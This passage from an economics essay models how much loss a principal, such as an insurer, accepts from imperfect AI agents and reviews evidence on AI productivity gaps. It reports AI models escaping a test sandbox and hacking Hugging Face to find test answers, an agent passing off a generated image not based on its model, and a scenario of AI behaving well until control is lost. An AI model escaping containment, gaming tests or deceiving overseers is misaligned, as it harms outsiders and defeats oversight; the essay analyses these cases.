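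Competition between suppliers lowers their margin, which leaves more room for agency loss before people become the better choice. Competition normally also gives the insurer a better fallback, which reduces the loss it will accept. But if the suppliers' agents have the same faults, switching suppliers does not avoid the loss those faults cause, and the insurer will accept more of that loss because the agents are cheaper.

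An established supplier may also be able to keep a second one out. In an example that Segal takes from earlier work on exclusive contracts, a newcomer needs enough customers to cover its costs, so each customer that signs an exclusive contract with the established seller makes the newcomer less likely to enter. An insurer that expects all the others to sign gains nothing by refusing, because the newcomer will stay out anyway, so it may sign in return for almost nothing. If every insurer reasons this way, each one's only alternative to the established supplier is its own staff.

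## What happens when the loss is hidden, delayed or borne by others?

An insurer can apply the tolerance bound only to losses it knows about, and it has reason to count only those it will pay for. Its AI agents may therefore do more damage than the bound allows without giving it a reason to stop using them. For example, before its rivals adopted AI, the insurer would get 15 million dollars a year from faithful agents and 10 million from people, with no exit cost, so its bound was 5 million.

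### Losses the insurer does not see

If its accounts captured everything, the insurer could choose well without knowing the agency loss at all. It would only have to compare its earnings with what people would bring in. But a valid claim that an agent wrongly refuses looks like a saving until the customer sues or moves to a rival. If the insurer overlooks an amount $u$ of its loss, it stays as long as

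$$L - u \le A - H + E$$

so the true loss can exceed the bound by $u$. The insurer can misjudge the right-hand side as well, as software developers did who thought AI tools had sped up their work when the tools had slowed it down.

Mistakes like these do not cancel out when the insurer chooses which work to hand over. Suppose it handles ten kinds of claim. On each kind, faithful agents would be worth 1 million dollars a year more than people, but the real agents would lose 1.2 million, so people are better for all ten. The insurer's estimates of the loss are right on average, but 0.5 million too low for five kinds and 0.5 million too high for the other five. It hands over the five kinds that seem to lose only 0.7 million, expects to gain 1.5 million in total, and ends up 1 million worse off. Dividing the department into pieces helps an insurer that knows the loss on each piece, but it also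 creates more chances to pick a piece the insurer has misjudged. If the insurer knew how unreliable its estimates were, it would rely on the average over all its claims, 1.2 million, and hand over nothing.

People seem to underestimate how far an AI system's choices differ from their own. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an online experiment from January 2025 with 300 people in the United States. The participants made nine choices with small sums of real money at stake. They then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen, on average, when it was told to decide for a human user in the same situations and one new one. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10 per cent of the right answer. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the participants were not told this.

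| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperating in a game where each player gains by cheating | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine situations, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On He and colleagues' accuracy scale, where 0 means that the prediction matched the people's average and 1 means that it matched the chatbot's, the nine results lie between 0.08 and 0.20. For the bet in the table, even this low score overstates the participants' accuracy, because they expected the chatbot to bet slightly more than people did and it bet far less.

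Participants also assumed that the chatbot resembled them personally. In most situations, someone who chose 10 tokens more than average expected the chatbot to choose about 4 more. Frequent AI users did no better than the rest. In a second experiment, 300 other people predicted human choices instead. They projected their own preferences about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

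He and colleagues derive the effect on delegation from a model and did not observe anyone delegating. In the model, a user can act on a rough guess, spend effort studying the problem, or hand it to the AI for free. The damage from a poor choice grows with the square of its distance from the ideal one, so a user who sees only a fraction $r$ of the AI's bias expects only $r^2$ of the damage. If $r$ is between 0.08 and 0.20, as in the experiment, the user expects between 0.6 and 4 per cent of the real damage and delegates too much.

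A better AI can even leave such a user worse off. Suppose a user with no time to study the problem loses 1 on average by acting on a rough guess, and sees only half of the AI's bias, which makes the loss from that bias look a quarter of its true size. If the bias causes a loss of 4.1, the loss appears to be slightly more than 1, so the user acts on the guess. If an improved version reduces the loss to 3.9, it appears to be 0.98, so the user delegates to the AI and loses 3.9 instead of 1.

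GPT-4o is now an old model, and in the experiment it had to answer immediately, without reasoning. A company that checks samples of its agents' work also knows more about them than someone guessing about a chatbot for 10 cents. He and colleagues acknowledge that newer systems may behave more as people expect, but they think people's habit of projecting their own preferences will last longer, because it doesn't depend on how well the AI is aligned.

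Checking samples may still miss a bias that the supplier built in. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) compared a Llama model before and after its maker trained it to follow certain values. After the training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it, and it favoured different stakeholders than before. An insurer might find each of its agents' decisions defensible and never learn that the agents would favour claimants, or shareholders, whatever it told them.

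### How much alignment is enough?

An insurer that is unsure what its agents will do can replace $L$ with the expected loss. It then accepts an agent that will probably lose little but might lose a lot, provided the expected loss is within the bound. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice for a principal that is uncertain how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and which decisions and options it has access to (its reach).

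They first ask when a principal should be willing to let the agent decide anything at all. If the two share the same values, the principal must trust the agent's expectations completely. For any payoff $X$ and any threshold $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

where $\mathbb{E}(X)$ is what the agent expects and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the principal's own expectation. So if the insurer learned that the agent expected at least 5 million dollars from some plan, it would have to expect at least 5 million too.

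If their values may differ, the condition is stricter still. The agent would have to share every preference between acts that the principal would have if the principal knew exactly what the agent believes and wants. This is roughly because, if they disagreed about even one pair of acts, the principal might face a choice between those two and would do better to choose alone. Hardly any agent, human or artificial, could meet this condition.

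A principal that hands over one kind of decision needs much less. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it and get nothing. Deciding for herself, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob could decide for her after learning one value that is not in the box. But he values the contents at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability, so he is sometimes too eager to open the box and sometimes too cautious. His decisions would bring her 2.33 on average if he shared her values, but they actually bring her 1.92. In terms of the tolerance bound, she would accept a loss of up to 0.33 and the actual loss is 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

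An agent that takes a large share of the value can still be worth using if it has access to better options than the principal does. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes and would earn 0.67 on average by choosing one at random. Bob has access to the same three and two much better ones, and would earn her 1.9 on average. She would gain by using him as long as he took less than 1.23, or about 65 per cent of the 1.9. Herrmann and colleagues point out that Bob could be worth using even if he did his worst for Alice, if his worst option were better than her best.

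For the insurer, reach might mean settling a hundred thousand claims on the morning after a storm, which its staff could never do. This would make faithful agents more valuable and raise the limit on the agency loss the insurer would accept. It would also let an agent repeat the same mistake across all of those claims.

### A rare disaster

Suppose the agents' only fault is a 1 per cent chance each year of an error that costs the insurer 300 million dollars. The expected loss is 3 million a year, which is within the bound, so the insurer keeps the agents and expects to be 2 million a year better off than with people. But one such error would wipe out 60 years of the agents' 5 million annual advantage before losses, and the chance of at least one error in 60 years is about 45 per cent.

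The insurer will learn little about this risk from experience. If the yearly chance were 2 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss would be 6 million and the insurer should go back to using people. But the chance of twenty years without a disaster is 82 per cent at the lower risk and 67 per cent at the higher one. An insurer that initially thought the two equally likely would still give the higher risk a 45 per cent chance after twenty years without a disaster. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn whether to delegate by trying both options many times, and in their preliminary simulations the principal settles on the better choice. They add that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise.

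The bound also treats a 1 per cent chance each year of losing 300 million as equivalent to losing 3 million every year, which few owners would. If another company would cover the risk for 4.5 million a year, the insurer could count that premium as its loss and would still do better with the agents. If nobody would cover it for less than 5 million a year, the insurer would have to carry the risk itself or go back to using people.

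A loss can also be certain but distant. If $L_t$ is the loss in year $t$, $r$ is the discount rate and $E_0$ is the one-off cost of leaving, the insurer does better to stay for good than to leave now if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{A - H - L_t}{(1+r)^t} \ge -E_0$$

Suppose that for 25 years the agents earn the insurer 5 million a year more than people would, and a court then orders the insurer to pay 300 million for valid claims that the agents refused. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the gains are worth 45 million today and the bill is worth 28 million, so the insurer adopts the agents. At 3 per cent, the gains are worth 87 million and the bill is worth 143 million, so it doesn't. Managers who expect to retire within 25 years may not count the bill at all.

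The sum should include only losses that the insurer would avoid by leaving. If the agents have already refused the claims, the insurer will have to pay for them whether or not it keeps the agents. An insurer that discovers the problem in year 24 may therefore have no reason to leave, even though it would never have adopted the agents if it had known.

### Keeping the option to leave

The choice is harder if the insurer can never rebuild its human department after closing it. Suppose it thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the agents lose 1 million a year and a 25 per cent chance that they lose 13 million, and that a year's trial on a small sample of claims would show which loss to expect. The expected loss is 4 million a year, which is within the bound. The table gives the present value of each plan relative to using people for ever, at a discount rate of 10 per cent.

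| Plan | Value, $ million |
|---|---|
| Adopt the agents now and close the department | 10 |
| Test the agents for a year, then adopt them only if the loss is small | 27.3 |
| Adopt the agents now but keep the staff for a year, then choose | 28.2, minus the cost of the idle staff |

Closing the department at once is the worst plan unless the idle staff cost a great deal, although it passes the test. The trial costs the insurer a year of gains, but it avoids a one-in-four chance of losing 8 million a year for ever. To allow for this, the insurer should subtract the value of the plan it gives up. If $V$ is the value today of the best plan that keeps its choice open, it should close the department only if

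$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le A - H - rV$$

With $V$ at 27.3 million, the insurer should accept an expected loss of at most about 2.3 million a year, instead of 5 million. The limit is far higher for an insurer that has already closed its department, because leaving has become costly. The same insurer should therefore be much stricter before it adopts the agents than it will be afterwards.

Waiting has this value only if the insurer learns something from it. A year's trial would almost never reveal a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and reserve staff help only if some warning comes before the worst of the damage. In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking AI systems would behave well until people could no longer take back what they had handed over, so neither a trial nor a reserve department would protect anyone.

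### When others pay

Suppose the insurer's owners have 100 million dollars in the company and limited liability protects their other assets. If the agents make the 300-million-dollar error, the company goes bankrupt and the owners lose 100 million. They therefore count only 1 million of the 3 million dollars in expected annual losses. People outside the company, including customers whose claims go unpaid, bear the other 2 million.

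Owners who can lose at most $W$ treat a yearly chance $p$ of damage $D$ as an expected yearly loss of $p\min(D, W)$, so any damage beyond $W$ doesn't matter to them. The table shows the highest yearly chance of disaster that the insurer would accept with a bound of 5 million.

| Damage, $ million | If the owners pay for everything | If they can lose at most 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5% |
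| 300 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

Harm can also fall on others when the company could easily pay, because nobody makes it. The arrangement is worth having for everyone together only if

$$L + X \le A - H + E$$

where $X$ is the harm that the agents do to others, minus the harm that people doing the same work would have done and any part that already counts in $L$. The insurer has no financial reason to look at $X$. The common loss in Pinter's model has the same effect, since each firm's agents add to a risk that mostly falls on other firms.

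### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models escaped from their isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law professor Gabriel Weil writes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that they were looking for the solutions to the test. Because its agents tried to cheat, OpenAI lost some of the test's value.

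Hugging Face bore the larger losses, though it had not asked for the test and gained nothing from it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed some of its internal datasets and several of its credentials. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, and OpenAI did not identify the models as its own until five days after the disclosure. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and that Hugging Face said five datasets were the only customer content involved. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company then had to close the flaws, rebuild the affected systems, replace the stolen credentials, hire outside forensic experts and report the attack to law enforcement.

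Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead of suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The damage was probably much smaller than the amount he requested.

A public interest law group did sue, asking a California court on 29 September to bar OpenAI from causing unauthorised access to computers. The group argued that responding to the incident had diverted work and resources, and accused OpenAI of "externalizing the harms" of its decisions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

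California's attorney general followed with a lawsuit on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it names the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites among the other parties affected. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

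One of California's arguments resembles the inequality with $X$ in it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the claim that unsafe tests put companies, government bodies and the public at more risk than the tests are worth to society. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct and to pay 2,500 dollars per defendant for each violation. The two named defendants would owe 400,000 dollars in total if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, and 88 million if each of the 17,600 recorded actions did. How much of the harm OpenAI takes into account may therefore depend on what counts as a violation.

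The incident shows how a principal's calculation can omit harm to others, but it is an unusual case of delegation. OpenAI was testing its agents and had deliberately weakened their safeguards, whereas an insurer would want its agents to settle claims with every safeguard on.

### Making the principal pay

Weil explains why a victim might find it hard to recover its costs. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable however carefully it had hired and trained that person. The law doesn't treat an AI system as an employee, so Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI or its staff had been negligent. That is difficult when even developers can't verify whether a model is aligned and the defendant holds most of the evidence. Lotz notes that a California law signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the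 AI acted on its own, but barring that defense doesn't prove that anyone was negligent.

If Weil is right, an insurer that replaces people with AI agents also sheds some of its liability. Suppose its employees wrongfully cause outsiders $1 million of harm a year, which the insurer must pay for. If its agents cause the same harm and nobody can prove negligence, the insurer saves $1 million a year by switching, though society as a whole gains nothing. That saving alone raises the limit on the agency loss it will accept by $1 million a year.

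Weil would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable, meaning liable even when they have taken reasonable care, as the law already does for people who use explosives or keep wild animals. But strict liability does not help when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, so he would also require developers to carry insurance. If the insurer also had to buy cover under this rule, for the full 300 million, it would pay a premium of at least 3 million a year and so would take the whole expected loss into account.

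Some risks cannot be insured because they are too large or would strike too many companies at once. For these, Weil suggests that courts award punitive damages after smaller incidents, scaled to the uninsurable risk the company took. Suppose the insurer's agents cause a minor incident in one year out of ten. They also carry a 1 per cent yearly chance of a 300-million-dollar disaster, and the owners ignore 2 million dollars a year of its expected cost. Punitive damages of 20 million dollars per minor incident would add the missing 2 million a year to the owners' expected costs. However, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened, and an agent that never caused a minor incident would never trigger the payment.

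## How large is the gap between AI-run and human-run work today?

The insurer's 10 and 15 million dollars are invented. To work out a real tolerance bound, we would need to know an activity's net value when people run it and when faithful AI agents run it. Hardly anyone has measured these values. Researchers have mostly measured things that are easier to observe, such as how many projects an AI agent can finish, how long people take with an AI assistant, or how much profit companies make.

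Even a perfect comparison between real agents and people would understate the gap, because real agents lose some of the value. The insurer receives 12.5 million dollars from its agents, 1.25 times what it would receive from a human-run department, although the gap is 1.5. The insurer already bears a loss of 2.5 million and would accept up to 2.5 million more, which is the difference between what the agents and the human-run department deliver.

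### Freelance projects

The most direct evidence on work that AI does alone comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from real freelance jobs. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test uses 240 projects gathered from freelancers on Upwork, a platform where clients hire people for single jobs, including floor plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web apps. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though the median cost was $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work without help. Three evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's version.

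When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 model had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1 per cent, based on the 218 projects that evaluators had scored before the US government restricted access to the model. The newer agents also had larger budgets and a second agent that criticised their drafts, so better models probably explain only part of the rise.

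An acceptance rate of 16 per cent does not mean that the gap is 0.16. What it is worth to a client depends on prices. Suppose a client lets an agent try each project first and hires a freelancer if the result is unacceptable. The freelancer charges $p$, the attempt costs $c$, checking it costs $k$, and the attempt succeeds with probability $s$. The client ends up with acceptable work either way, so only the costs matter, and trying the agent first saves on average

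$$p - \left[c + k + (1-s)\,p\right] = s\,p - c - k$$

The client gains only if the attempt and the check together cost less than $sp$. The table gives this break-even cost for the average and median projects, and the most that each agent could spend. The figures are based on the assumption that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects. This may be roughly right, since the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as the time a project took a person increased.

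| Best attempt by | Work accepted | Break-even, $632.60 project | Break-even, $200 project | Agent's spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | $16 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.3% | $40 | $13 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% | $53 | $17 | $50 |
| Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | $100 | $32 | $150 |

A client who tried Fable 5 first on every average-priced project would lose about 50 dollars per project if the agent always spent its whole budget, not counting the cost of checking the results. Most attempts cost less than the full budget, so the true figure is better, but trying the agent on every project was at best a small gain.

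A client who knew in advance which projects the agent could do would spend at most 150 dollars on each of those and send the rest straight to freelancers. This would save at least 76 dollars per project over the whole set, or 12 per cent of the bill. On the projects the agent can do, the tolerance bound is the difference in price, about 480 dollars on an average project. At the launch of the index, the agents' successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval, so a client could make a reasonable guess about which projects to give an agent.

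Scale Labs also reports cost savings, but it counts a failed project as a saving of zero. That leaves out what the client spent on the failed attempt, which is a large omission when five attempts in six fail.

Clients also have to check AI work, and careless checking is risky. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not based on it. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3 per cent, so people would have rejected at least 65 per cent of the work the judge accepted. A client who relied on such a judge would have a much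 larger loss than its records showed.

The Remote Labor Index covers work that somebody can specify once and judge at the end. It leaves out physical labour, projects that take a long time to evaluate and any work done directly with clients, so it is a poor guide to an insurer's claims department. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rates the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

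### Good enough for the price

Clients usually judge a piece of work by what they gain from it, not by whether it is as good as a professional's. Suppose a designer charges a café owner 200 dollars for a poster worth 250 dollars to her, so she gains 50 dollars. An AI system's poster is worth only 150 dollars to her, but it costs 25, mostly in her own time, so she gains 125. The gap, measured as the ratio of the two gains, is 2.5, and she would accept an agency loss of up to 75 dollars from the AI. The Remote Labor Index, which compares AI work with a professional's, would have marked the AI's poster as a failure.

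Many clients seem to be making this calculation. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of 500 dollars or less. Entry-level projects on the platform fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 per cent for the whole market. A data firm that examined more than 2.2 million projects from 2025 found 32 per cent fewer writing jobs and 20 per cent fewer translation jobs. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page lists a survey of 1,106 employed Americans in which one in five said that AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor.

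Huxiu's figures are better evidence about the gap than a test score in one respect, because the clients were choosing with their own money. But some of the missing jobs may have disappeared because clients had less to spend, and the figures don't separate those from jobs that went to AI. Clients who switched may also have overlooked mistakes in the AI's translations. If there are many such mistakes, some clients are accepting a larger loss than they would if they knew about them.

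The fallback is also changing. Contracts on Upwork for generative AI and creative work rose 90 per cent in a year, but the average contract paid 13 per cent less. If freelancers are using AI and competing on price, the café owner's best alternative to making the poster herself may be a designer who charges less than before, which would lower the loss she accepts from an AI agent.

### Tests of newer models

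Epoch AI has tried several models newer and stronger than Fable 5 on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks typical of its staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each of six models got one attempt, with about the same background information as a new employee and no help. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, and the models did better on well-defined coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed broad judgment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models on real Epoch tasks in November, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

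The gap for a whole job done by AI alone is therefore probably below 1 for Epoch, and the tolerance bound for dismissing an employee is zero. But a single attempt without feedback is a harsh test. A manager could send the work back with comments, as they would with a new employee, and a draft that falls short may still save a person several hours.

The same generation of models does much better on tasks with a clear right answer. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks from 55 industries with verifiable outcomes, the best agent passes 45.9 per cent. At that rate, a client could spend up to 290 dollars on attempting and checking a job that would cost 632.60 dollars from a freelancer. The difference from Fable 5's 15.8 per cent reflects both newer models and easier checking, so I would not read it as a tripling of ability since July.

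### A business with no human version

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least 20,000 dollars a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues.

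The service has launched, but nobody can say whether its AI-run value is above zero until it has paying customers. Suppose it earned 20,000 dollars. Hiring people to read 201 governments' agendas would cost far more than that, so Mollick would not run the business without AI. His human-run value is therefore zero, the ratio $A/H$ is undefined, and the tolerance bound is the whole 20,000 dollars. If the agents' faults cost him 18,000 dollars, he would still get 2,000 dollars for four hours' work a year. A principal has reason to accept very large agency losses in activities that only AI makes worthwhile.

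### Developers with and without AI

Most people who use AI at work still do the job themselves with an AI system helping, so the fallback is the same person without the assistant. If the work is equally good either way, the principal can gain at most the pay for the hours saved, minus the price of the tool. Suppose the insurer pays its human claims handlers 8 million dollars a year. An assistant that saved them a tenth of their time would be worth 0.8 million dollars a year, and the gap would be 1.08.

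Between February and June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had experienced open-source developers list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, although the developers thought AI had made them faster. If an assistant slowed the insurer's handlers as much, it would add 1.52 million dollars to the wage bill and the gap would be 0.85. The insurer should then drop the assistant, but might well keep it because its staff liked it.

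METR (2026) reports a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 per cent less. Savings of that size would mean a gap of 1.14 or 1.03 for the insurer. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the estimates unreliable.

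Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the experiment because they would have had to do about half their tasks unaided. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The experiment therefore missed the developers and tasks likely to gain most from AI, and METR thinks its figures are probably a lower bound on the true gain.

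These refusals are evidence of how much worse developers find the fallback of working without AI. METR paid 50 dollars an hour for work the developers had chosen themselves, and banned AI for half of those hours. A developer who refused only because of the ban gave up 50 dollars for every hour to avoid it, so an hour without AI must have seemed at least 100 dollars worse than an hour with it. This is a high-end estimate, since some may have refused because they disliked recording their time or found the pay too low after METR cut it from 150 dollars an hour.

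The refusals do not show how much faster AI makes developers, because those in the first experiment badly misjudged its effect on their speed. But a principal decides whether to stay with AI based on what it believes. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. That could mean that AI-run work has become more valuable, or that working unaided has become harder through lack of practice. Either change widens the gap and raises the loss that the developer will accept.

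TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data to see how much the missing tasks might matter. AI saved 6 per cent of developers' time overall, 12 per cent on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. TFD reached an estimate of 20 per cent by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest gains. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and does not present the result as a best guess. Developers' tools have improved since late 2025, so neither 6 nor 20 per cent is a current figure.

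### Faster research at AI companies

The largest claims come from the companies that make AI. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*, cites OpenAI's report that its coding agents log 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. This figure measures effort, so we can't calculate the gap from it without knowing how much of the agents' work was useful.

Counting code has a similar weakness. Suppose researchers spend a share $n$ of their time on things other than coding, AI makes coding $k$ times as fast, and each project needs the same mixture of both as before. Research then speeds up by a factor of

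$$\frac{1}{n + (1-n)/k}$$

If researchers spend half their time coding, a tenfold increase in coding speed makes research 1.8 times as fast, and no increase could more than double its speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this kind of reasoning to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers work from the growth in the company's code, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. One commenter on his post said that AI greatly increased their code output and let them test more product ideas, but that they found about as many good ones as before.

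METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the speed of research more directly, using Anthropic's scores on a broad index of AI capabilities, including the scores of unreleased models. The scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes a wider range of about 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and rules out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

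Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If 12 and 1.9 both measured the gap, a principal would accept losing up to 92 per cent of the AI-run value on the first figure and up to 47 per cent on the second. The lower figure is more credible because it comes from test results, while the higher one comes from informal polls and interviews. In an earlier review of an Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the wording, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such effects. Productivity on each person's tasks could also rise twelvefold without the company's progress rising as much, for the reason in the formula.

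Even the 1.9 figure does not measure the gap that the bound needs, because it compares Anthropic with itself a year earlier, when its staff already used AI, and it leaves out the cost of the extra computing. Outsiders also cannot check it fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that limit in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and said that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it is hard to say exactly how much. People still direct the work, so it is AI-assisted rather than AI-run. In October, Epoch AI's answer to whether AI could automate AI research was "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

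### Profits

If AI made companies much more productive, we might expect their profits to rise. Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, reports that Apollo's chief economist found flat profit margins and flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker across 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms.

The gap can be large even when margins are flat. Once rivals also use AI agents, competition passes much of the savings on to customers, so the insurer could be earning the same 10 million dollars as before AI even though its gap had risen to 2.75.

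Revenue per worker is a better measure of how much work companies have handed over to AI agents. A company that replaced a quarter of its staff with agents and sold as much as before would have a third more revenue per worker, unless its prices fell. So either most of these companies have not replaced many people, or they have cut prices by about as much as they have saved.

### One success and the average

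Anthropic says that one of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with its own drivers, windows and login screen, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A human team would probably have needed many months, so the gap for writing a prototype from scratch may be very large. But someone who just needs an operating system can download a mature one for free, and that fallback is worth more to them than the prototype.

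Companies also choose which successes to announce. Suppose an agent does a job for a tenth of what people charge, but succeeds only one time in ten. A client that tries the agent on every job and pays people to redo the failures spends as much as if it had used only people, and more once it pays for checking. An announcement covering only the successes would still show a tenfold cost gap.

The evidence supports very different gaps for narrow tasks and whole activities. The table gives each result as $g$, the amount of acceptable work that the same money or time produces with AI divided by the amount it produces without. The last column, $1 - 1/g$, is the further share that a principal would accept losing if there were no exit cost. This loss is on top of whatever the agents already lost, which the measured results include.

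| Work | Ratio | Further loss accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All Remote Labor Index projects, Fable 5 tried on each | 0.93 | none |
| The same projects, if the client knows which ones suit the agent | 1.14 | 12% |
| Software tasks with an AI assistant, early 2025 | 0.84 | none |
| Software tasks with an AI assistant, late 2025 | 1.04 to 1.22 | 4% to 18% |
| Only the freelance projects the agent can finish | 4.2 | 76% |
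| A task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without | 10 | 90% |

The freelance rows assume an average price and an agent that spends its full 150 dollars, and they leave out the client's checking of the work. The last row is one developer's own estimate. If progress on tests were worth as much as it looks, Anthropic's 1.9 would fall between the figures for whole activities and those for narrow tasks.

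For whole activities, the measured gap runs from slightly below 1 to about 1.2, and perhaps to 2 in AI research. For well-chosen tasks it can be 4 to 10 or more. A principal that can separate its work will hand over those tasks first, so AI agents today disproportionately do work where the bound is already high. The café owner would keep using AI for her posters even if it wasted more than half of their potential value to her after costs, but she would not let it run the café.

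## How large could the gap become if AI can do most of the work?

The measured gap for whole activities is still small, mainly because people do the parts that agents cannot do well. Simple arithmetic shows how far the gap could widen as agents take over more of those parts.

Suppose AI agents can do a share $s$ of the insurer's claims work, measured by what that work costs when people do it. A dollar spent on agents buys $k$ times as much of this work as a dollar spent on people. As with research in which only the coding gets faster, the part that people still do limits the total gain, and the same budget buys more work by a factor of

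$$g = \frac{1}{1-s+s/k}$$

With no exit cost, the largest share of AI-run value that a principal will give up is $1-1/g$. Substituting gives

$$1-\frac{1}{g} = s\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

The loss the insurer will accept can never exceed $s$, the automated share, because even agents that cost nothing would save the insurer only what it used to spend on the work they took over. If agents do half the work at a tenth of the cost, the gap is 1.8 and the insurer will accept losing at most 45 per cent. If they do 90 per cent of the work at a hundredth of the cost, the gap is about 9 and the limit is 89 per cent.

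| Share of work automated (s) | Agents 2 times as cheap | 10 times | 100 times | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 19.8% | 20% |
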